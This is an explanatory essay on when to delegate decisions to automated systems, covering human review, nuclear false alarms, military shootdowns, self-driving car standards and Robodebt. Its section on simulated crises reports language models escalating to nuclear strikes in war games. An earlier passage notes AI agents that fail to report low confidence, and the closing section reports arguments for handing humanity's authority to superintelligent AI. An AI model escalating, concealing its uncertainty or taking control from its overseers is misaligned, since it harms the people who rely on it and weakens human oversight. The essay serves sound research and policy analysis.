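The reviewer in the opening example makes a good system worse by checking every decision, but can make it better under a different arrangement. The table is based on the assumptions that a third person settles disagreements correctly 80% of the time, and that the system marks 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as doubtful, including 160 of its 200 errors.

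| Arrangement | Errors per 10,000 decisions | Decisions that people examine |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 200 | None |
| Reviewer can overrule any decision | 238 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer checks every decision, and a third person settles disagreements | 172 | 10,000, and 158 of them twice |
| Reviewer can overrule only doubtful decisions | 160 | 1,000 |

Sending the reviewer only the doubtful cases works best here, even though the reviewer is no more skilled than before. Of the doubtful decisions, 16% are wrong, so reviewers need to be only about five times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one to fix more errors than they introduce. They also read a tenth as many cases, which gives them more time for each.

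Sending doubtful cases to a person depends on the system's ability to recognize them. This would not have worked for KataGo, whose confidence stayed high until just before it lost, and some recent AI agents have become worse at reporting lower confidence when they fail. An organization can guard against this by also having people review a random sample of confident decisions.

Another option is to divide the work so that the person and the system each do the parts they are better at. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed such a division in advance, and their results were inconclusive. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labor had better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

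Zhang explored a similar idea with airline pilots who have to divert to another airport. The software can help pilots throughout the decision and recommend an airport only toward the end. Pilots who have already worked through the options are better able to notice a bad recommendation. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and design studies with pilots, so it doesn't show how many errors the approach would prevent.

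Whatever the arrangement, the system and the person need to be tested together, not just separately. Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend doing this on cases where the AI does well, does poorly and fails. Airports use a version of this in daily work, when software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. About 80 planted errors would be enough to measure a 30% catch rate to within ten percentage points. Measuring how often a reviewer changes a correct decision to a wrong one takes much longer, because measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.3 points would require about 4,000 decisions that testers know to be correct.

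## What does the record of military automation and nuclear warning show?

No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so missile-warning crews have never seen the event they watch for. But their systems have produced false alarms, and investigators have documented several well enough to show what failed and why nobody launched.

### A simulated attack on live screens

In 1979 NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command in Colorado, received data from satellites that detected the heat of missile launches and from radars that tracked missiles in flight. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon, a backup post in Maryland and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to those posts, so staff there could use the data to check NORAD's analysis.

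On November 9, 1979, U.S. warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after six minutes satellites had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

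*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning computers. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then set up a separate test facility for $16 million.

The simulation imitated a real attack, so staff could not have dismissed it just for looking odd and needed the sensor data to tell that it was false. Fairly low tensions with the Soviet Union also helped, because they made some people skeptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

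### The 46-cent chip

Seven months later, a 46-cent chip failed in a NORAD communications computer. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of June 3 from declassified documents that sometimes disagree.

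| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
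| 2:49 | The officer raises it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarm and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Staff gave three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers.

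The White House may not have shared that confidence. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in his memoirs that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980, which better fits a 3 a.m. call.

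The false warnings returned on June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognized the error and prevented anything irrevocable. Podvig is less reassured, because the staff had direct sensor data showing no attack yet followed their checklists for half an hour, and SAC repeated the alert three days later, when the fault was already known. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

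The people on duty rejected the false warning, but the nature of the fault made it much easier to spot. The chip had corrupted only the messages from NORAD, not the direct sensor data, and its numbers made little sense. If one computer program had combined all the data into a single convincing assessment, the same staff would have had much less to check it against. NORAD addressed part of this problem by changing the format of the test messages and installing a display that let its staff see what it was sending to the other posts, which they previously could not do. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

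### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Near the autumn equinox, the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

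Relations with the United States were very tense, and Petrov had little time. He had been told repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he decided that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Soviet ground radars also detected no missiles, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. He reported a false alarm.

The common description of Petrov as the man who saved the world probably overstates his role. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed the warning, and Soviet plans called for launching only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. But Petrov's judgment was right, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

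Petrov drew on knowledge of American strategy that was not programmed into the satellite software. Programmers could have added a rule to ignore small attacks, but an enemy who learned of it could have started with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, and the same attack could have misled Petrov.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Petrov had good reason to doubt the alarm even before he counted the missiles, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the warning system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives one false alarm a year. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

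chance of attack given an alarm = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.99999 × 1/365) ≈ 0.0036

The chance that an alarm is real is about 0.4%, or 1 in 278. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, we would expect one attack and 274 false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change that chance, but halving the number of false alarms would almost double it, to about 0.7%.

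The number of false alarms depends on what counts as an alarm. According to Hart and Goldwater, American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about sensor readings and other events, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four events in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final stage, which would have brought in the president. With 78 false alarms a year, the chance that any given alarm was real would be about 1 in 22,000.

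A second kind of sensor helps a lot. Suppose radars would confirm 99% of real attacks but only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. If the radars also report missiles, the chance of an attack rises from 0.4% to about 78%. If they report nothing, it falls to about 1 in 28,000. These figures assume that the two systems don't fail for the same reason. A simulation that reached both sets of displays could make both show an attack that wasn't happening.

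The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm from one system is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% |

Officers could therefore reasonably take the same alarm much more seriously in a crisis. But nobody can measure the daily chance of an attack, and leaders who wrongly believe war is near will also trust a false alarm too much. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tensions.

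An alarm can justify a response even when an attack is unlikely. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 278, a response is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent in a real attack is more than 277 times the harm it would cause in a false alarm. Starting bomber engines easily meets that condition, as long as the other side doesn't mistake it for preparation to attack. Launching missiles doesn't, because in a false alarm it would start the nuclear war that the warning system is meant to help prevent.

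The main argument for automation is that people may not have time to decide. According to Gates, Brzezinski believed the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, in case an American strike killed its leaders. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles, but only after conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership were met. Those conditions are much stronger evidence of an attack than a satellite alarm, and people still had to act. But a mistaken launch would still be irreversible.

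The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In 1960, a radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for missiles. By the zero-failure rule, the 66 years since then without an accidental launch rule out only rates higher than about one every 22 years.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed, but crew members told the captain that it was descending toward the ship and speeding up, as an attacking fighter would. One also reported a military identification code, although the recorded data showed that the airliner was sending a civilian one.

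The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, the airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's military also used, and it did not answer radio warnings. The captain fired about seven minutes after takeoff. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of data to fit an expected attack may have played a major role. It also recommended improving the displays, because the large screens did not show altitude.

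A program that checked whether the aircraft was climbing would have corrected one of the crew's worst mistakes. But the climb alone would not have shown that the aircraft was an airliner, so the case is better evidence for using software to check people's claims than for letting software fire weapons.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air defense battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence found several contributing causes, including the Patriot's classification rules, the crew's training and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. The battery also lacked its normal communications links, through which the crew might have gotten a second opinion.

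On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander had ordered the launchers to be made ready after a false missile track appeared. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It judged that the system had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, engaging nine, but that its largely automatic operation and crews trained to trust it were poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot. An error that rare would be hard to find in testing. The board recommended giving operators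 more control and a better picture of the airspace.

Human approval of the shot did not save the Tornado's crew. Automatic fire is sometimes reasonable, because a ballistic missile may leave too little time for discussion and can kill many soldiers if it gets through. The case for it is strongest where incoming missiles are common and friendly aircraft stay away. It was much weaker in Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

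### A system that takes control from the pilot

Since 2014, many American F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright and pulls up hard, then returns control.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a tight turn, and the aircraft dived at more than 600 knots while the instructor shouted at him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In cases like this, flight data can show fairly clearly what would have happened without it.

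Here the software takes over at the moment of greatest danger, and waiting for the pilot's approval would defeat the purpose, since the pilot may be unconscious. Several features make that delegation reasonable:

- The system has one job, and it can measure what it needs to know: the aircraft's position, its motion and the height of the ground.
- It waits until almost any alert pilot would already have pulled up, so most activations should be real emergencies.
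- An unnecessary activation usually costs a few seconds of unwanted climbing, and the pilot can override it.
- If the system fails to act, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it.
- Engineers could test it on real aircraft by flying toward imaginary ground set safely above the real terrain.

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to get in the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. That order made sense because pilots had often ignored or switched off earlier warning systems that gave too many false alarms.

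The system still depends on accurate maps and sensors, and a sudden climb could be dangerous in combat. But even if half its activations were unnecessary, it would probably do far more good than harm. An automatic nuclear launch has almost none of these advantages. Enemy intentions can't be measured like altitude, nobody can rehearse the real event, and there is no pilot to take back control after a false alarm.

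### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models make decisions in imaginary wars. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, the models chose among 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

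That study had no human baseline, but Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, working in teams, and to models that simulated such teams. The models and the experts often chose similar actions, but they differed on important choices, and the models' behavior depended on how the researchers set up the simulated discussion. The models barely changed their choices when told that the players were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

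In a 2026 study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of them. No model gave in, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in those with a deadline.

The result of 20 games out of 21 is not an estimate of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The models may treat the exercise as fiction, a list of options that includes nuclear strikes may prompt them to choose one, and nobody dies if they do. Human players also take risks in war games that they might never take in office. Newer models may also behave differently.

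But for the same reasons, we would learn little about a real crisis if models behaved peacefully in a thousand games. The more useful finding is that seemingly small changes, such as a deadline, can greatly alter a model's choices. An officer who asked such a model for advice would have trouble knowing whether its answer reflected the situation or the way someone had described it.

### What governments and companies say about human control

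The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Such weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, as well as realistic testing. The directive exempts some systems from senior approval, including human-supervised ones that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast for people to handle.

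American policy is stricter for nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. The word "informing" matters because the 1979 and 1980 alarms began with bad information rather than a machine that could launch missiles.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might prove critical to national defense in the future, and said that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. He gave no failure rate and did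 not specify how reliable they would need to be.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon was threatening to cancel the company's contract. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The two sides' stated positions on the weapons were therefore closer than the dispute suggests. They disagreed mainly about whether a supplier should be able to write such a limit into a contract.

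In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping also affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version would leave smaller operations open to full automation.

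Xi's published remark was more general. He said the two countries should work together to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. People could be "involved", as the Patriot crews of 2003 were, by doing anything from approving each strike to switching on a system that then chooses its own targets.

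The two countries had made more concrete plans in September for a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, and their militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Such a channel could help reduce the danger that one country's response to a false alarm leads the other to go on alert. In 1980, reporters asked American officials whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off in a false alarm and respond with an alert of their own, and the officials could not rule it out.

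## How safe is safe enough to hand over a decision?

American policy keeps a person in the loop for nuclear weapons, however reliable the machines are. For cars, medical software and most other systems, someone has to decide how reliable they must be. Regulators and researchers have proposed several standards, and a system can meet one but fail another.

### Safer than whom?

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted the public on three standards for self-driving cars: safer overall than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes a crash. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, according to the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

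The average driver is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose careful drivers have 1 crash per million miles, and impaired drivers, who account for 10% of miles, have 10. The average is then 1.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). A car 10% safer than average would have 1.71 crashes per million miles, 71% more than a careful driver. To match a careful driver, it would have to be about 47% safer than average.

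Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The draft of June 2026 sets the standard at that level and no higher. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond a planned UN regulation with almost the same wording would delay cars that could save lives. When an earlier government proposed this standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

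Officials plan to judge new cars by their behavior, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, because a new model has no crash record. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test, which would compare the car with a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. Such a test covers only the situations that examiners think of. A car could do well on it and still stall in an intersection during a power cut, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the government to assess how the whole fleet performs every year.

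Requiring a machine to beat the best people makes sense if they would otherwise do the job. But most patients never see the best doctors, and many people with diabetes get no eye examination. Rejecting a program that is better than the care they would otherwise get would leave them worse off.

Often the realistic alternative to delegation is a person advised by the machine. As in the experiments with birds and fake hotel reviews, the pair can do better or worse than the machine alone, so a machine that beats unaided people may still do worse than a person it advises.

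A safety standard can be a fixed limit that requires no comparison with people, such as aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours or the accuracy thresholds that the eye-disease software IDx-DR had to exceed in its trial. The US Food and Drug Administration requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective for its intended use, and weighs the device's benefits against its risks. For most AI devices, manufacturers use a quicker route and show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Such a device may reach hospitals without anyone having compared it with a doctor.

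| Standard | Who uses or has proposed it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average person | One of the law commissions' options | The average includes people who shouldn't be doing the job |
| As good as a careful and competent person | British law, planned UN regulation | Nobody records how often careful people fail |
| Better than the best people | The law commissions' crash-free driver comes close | May block systems that would help people who never get the best |
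| Better than a person with the machine's help | Researchers who test people and AI together | Requires testing the person, the machine and the pair |
| Below a fixed risk | Aviation, nuclear power, the IDx-DR trial | The limit may be far above or below what people achieve |

### Accuracy without a number

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum accuracy for high-risk systems, which range from exam grading to machinery. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires each high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and its instructions to declare that level. A declared accuracy of 90% could therefore be enough for one use and far too low for another.

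The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A reviewer who can override a system may still make it less accurate, so complying with these rules doesn't establish that the oversight works.

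None of these requirements applies yet. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the systems that the Act lists by use, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. These systems include AI in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and the original date was August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the requirements will apply from August 2, 2028. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that were supposed to define "appropriate" in practice. By October 2026, the bodies had published only one, which covers how companies manage quality.

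### The case for not waiting

A high safety bar can also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios for how the cars might arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

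Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported that, under every combination of conditions Kalra and Groves explored, releasing the cars early saved more lives over the long term than waiting. Early release also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all of those combinations. In some scenarios the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives. Waiting came closest to matching early release when the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

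A much simpler model helps test that reasoning. Imagine a country with 10,000 road deaths a year, where driverless cars do a fifth of the driving as soon as the government allows them. Cars that are 10% safer than people save 200 lives a year (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1), and cars that are 75% safer save 1,500. Suppose developers would need ten years of testing to make the cars 75% safer instead of 10%, and we count the lives saved over 20 years.

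| What happens after early release | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Real use halves the time to improve, to five years | 23,500 | 15,000 |
| Real use doesn't speed up improvement | 17,000 | 15,000 |
| A terrible crash leads to a ban from year 3 through year 15 | 7,900 | 15,000 |
| The cars turn out to be 10% more dangerous than people for ten years | 13,000 | 15,000 |

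Early release does much better than waiting in the first row, slightly better in the second, and worse in the other two. If waiting would avoid the ban, early release is the better choice as long as the chance of a ban is below about 54% when real use speeds up improvement, or about 22% when it doesn't.

Waymo's history only partly supports the premise that use speeds up improvement. Driving on public roads exposed problems, such as the school-bus violations, that the company could then work on. But Waymo didn't need widespread use to become much safer than people. The British consultation cites research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, a distance that American drivers together cover in about ten minutes. Developers may therefore learn much of what they need from a small fleet, which a government could allow without opening the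 market to everybody.

Bad accidents have so far ended some companies' self-driving programs, but not the technology, and Waymo has kept expanding. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian. But each of those accidents had one victim, and a software fault that killed hundreds of people in a day might provoke a very different reaction.

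The fourth row of the table is the hardest to rule out. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, cars that are 10% less deadly than human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing any reduction in deaths. That is nearly 190 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. A regulator who approves cars at "10% safer" would be relying on crash and injury data and hoping that deaths follow the same pattern.

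The effect on safety also depends on who switches. In the earlier example, switching to a car that is 10% safer than average cuts a drunk driver's crash rate from 10 to 1.71 per million miles but raises a careful driver's from 1 to 1.71. A policy that first attracted sober commuters could therefore lead to more deaths even if the car were safer than average. The argument for early release is strong for cars that are clearly safer than a careful driver, but weak for cars that are barely safer than average.

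### How much safer people want machines to be

The public generally asks for much more than 10%. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people for a 2019 study. Some judged whether various levels of risk were acceptable for self-driving cars, and others judged the same levels for ordinary cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of today's.

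Waymo's cars have an injury crash rate 82% below that of human drivers, which makes them about five and a half times as safe by that measure. That meets the first demand but falls far short of the second, and nobody yet knows whether the same ratio holds for deaths.

Part of the demand comes from overconfidence. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that most people consider themselves safer than the average driver, so a car that is only just safer than average seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Some of them are right, like the careful driver in the example, but most people can't be far better than average.

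British participants were less demanding. In six workshops for the Department for Transport, people moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average. The department also cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that exceeding that standard could significantly increase public support.

Governments have a practical reason to take these views seriously, because the cars can't save lives if nobody will ride in them. But survey respondents are judging hypothetical cars, and they may accept more risk after a few uneventful rides. Waiting for cars that are a hundred times as safe would also mean accepting the deaths that human drivers cause in the meantime.

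### Ten thousand people and one program

A system can meet all of these standards on average and still sometimes fail everywhere at once. Suppose 10,000 officials each decide one case a day and get 1% of them wrong. They make about 100 errors a day, for many unrelated reasons. A single program then replaces them. Each day it has a 0.1% chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise it makes no errors.

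| | 10,000 people | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 100 | 10 |
| Errors on a typical day | About 100 | 0 |
| Errors on the worst day in 1,000 | About 130 | 10,000 |
| Errors left uncorrected over 1,000 days, on average, if staff can correct 200 a day | 0 | 9,800 |

The program makes a tenth as many errors but leaves far more people with a wrong decision, because staff can't correct 10,000 mistakes in one day. If harm simply added up and nobody could correct any mistakes, the program would be the better choice.

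The danger would also be easy to miss in testing. In a 300-day test, the program would make 3 million decisions and have a 74% chance of getting them all right. If it did, someone who applied the zero-failure rule to all 3 million would conclude that it fails less than once in a million decisions. The true average is once in a thousand. The estimate would be wrong because the test contained only 300 independent chances for the fault to appear.

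From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a simple program to look for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they were unemployed and entitled to benefits. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A careless official might have made the same mistake in a few files, but the program made it in every file the rule covered.

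Organizations can reduce the damage from a shared fault without making faults rarer. If the 10,000 decisions are spread evenly over the day and staff notice the fault and switch the program off within an hour, it makes about 420 wrong decisions instead of 10,000. Installing updates in a few offices first also limits the damage, but only from faults that the update introduces.

### When the bar should be higher

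Severity and reversibility can be put into a rough formula:

highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable harm per decision / (harm per failure × share of failures that nobody can undo)

Suppose a government will accept one unit of lasting harm per 1,000 decisions, where one unit is the harm of wrongly refusing someone a small refund.

| Decision | Harm per failure | Share nobody can undo | Highest acceptable failure rate |
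|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a small refund | 1 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Stopping a welfare payment | 10 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Setting the dose of a dangerous drug | 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 900,000 |

People will disagree about the harm figures because they are value judgments. But the formula shows why a single accuracy requirement for all AI would make little sense. An appeals process that corrects most mistakes can justify using a less reliable program, as long as appeals are heard in time to prevent harm such as a missed rent payment.

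If human staff also fail more often than the formula allows, the limit should be a target for both people and computers, and whichever performs better should do the work in the meantime.

The formula uses average harm, so it also needs a separate limit on how many wrong decisions a system could make before someone notices and stops it. A program that sets drug doses for a whole country might meet the 1 in 900,000 limit and still be too dangerous to run without a second check that fails for different reasons.

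### Objections that no failure rate answers

Even a very reliable system will sometimes harm someone, and that person may want to know who is responsible. The British Act settles this in advance for cars. While a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for how it drives, as Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* explains, and a company is responsible instead. Companies must also disclose safety data or face criminal penalties, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety*. This is a good approach when a fault leaves clear evidence, such as a crash, but a weaker one for a refused loan or job application, because the applicant may never find out that the program made a mistake.

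People who face a serious decision may also want another person to hear them. European data protection law gives them a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. A hearing can improve accuracy, since people know facts about their own lives that aren't in any database. Many Robodebt victims, for example, could have shown that they had been out of work. Defenders of the right add that it matters even when a hearing doesn't change the decision, because it treats the person as someone who is owed an explanation.

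One reply is that a program can decide first and a person can hear appeals. That keeps most of the speed, and reviewers see cases where errors are probably more common. But people who are ill, busy or afraid of officials often don't appeal, so the remaining errors may fall mostly on them. An appeal also does little good if the reviewer can't change the result, and it can't help with decisions that must be made within a second, such as braking.

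Total injuries can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose driverless cars cut injuries in a city from 100 a year to 60. Injuries to people in cars fall from 90 to 40, but injuries to pedestrians double from 10 to 20. This would meet the British requirement that roads become safer overall, although pedestrians never agreed to the trade and gain nothing from it. (Waymo's record shows no such transfer of risk, as its cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do.) Regulators can set a limit for each group as well as for the total. If everyone's risk falls, the objection is much weaker. Different people will be hurt than before, but nobody could have known beforehand who they would be.

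Finally, an organization may lose the ability to take a decision back from the program. Experienced staff leave, those who remain get out of practice, and after a few years the organization can't realistically switch the program off. To stay in practice, it could have people decide a random 5% of cases without the program, which would also provide an up-to-date human baseline. In the earlier example, that would be 500 cases a day, in which people would make about 5 errors instead of the program's average of 0.5. Someone would have to explain to the people harmed by the extra errors why they got the less reliable service. This may still be worthwhile, because the organization would need staff who could take over if the program got all 10,000 cases wrong one day.

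### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger kind of delegation. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than any person. They argue that if driverless cars are measurably safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Likewise, they argue, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

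Others reach the same conclusion with regret. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a worker at a large AI company who expected an AI to rule over people and hoped it would be benevolent. The worker did not want AI rule, but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists and preferred it to everyone dying.

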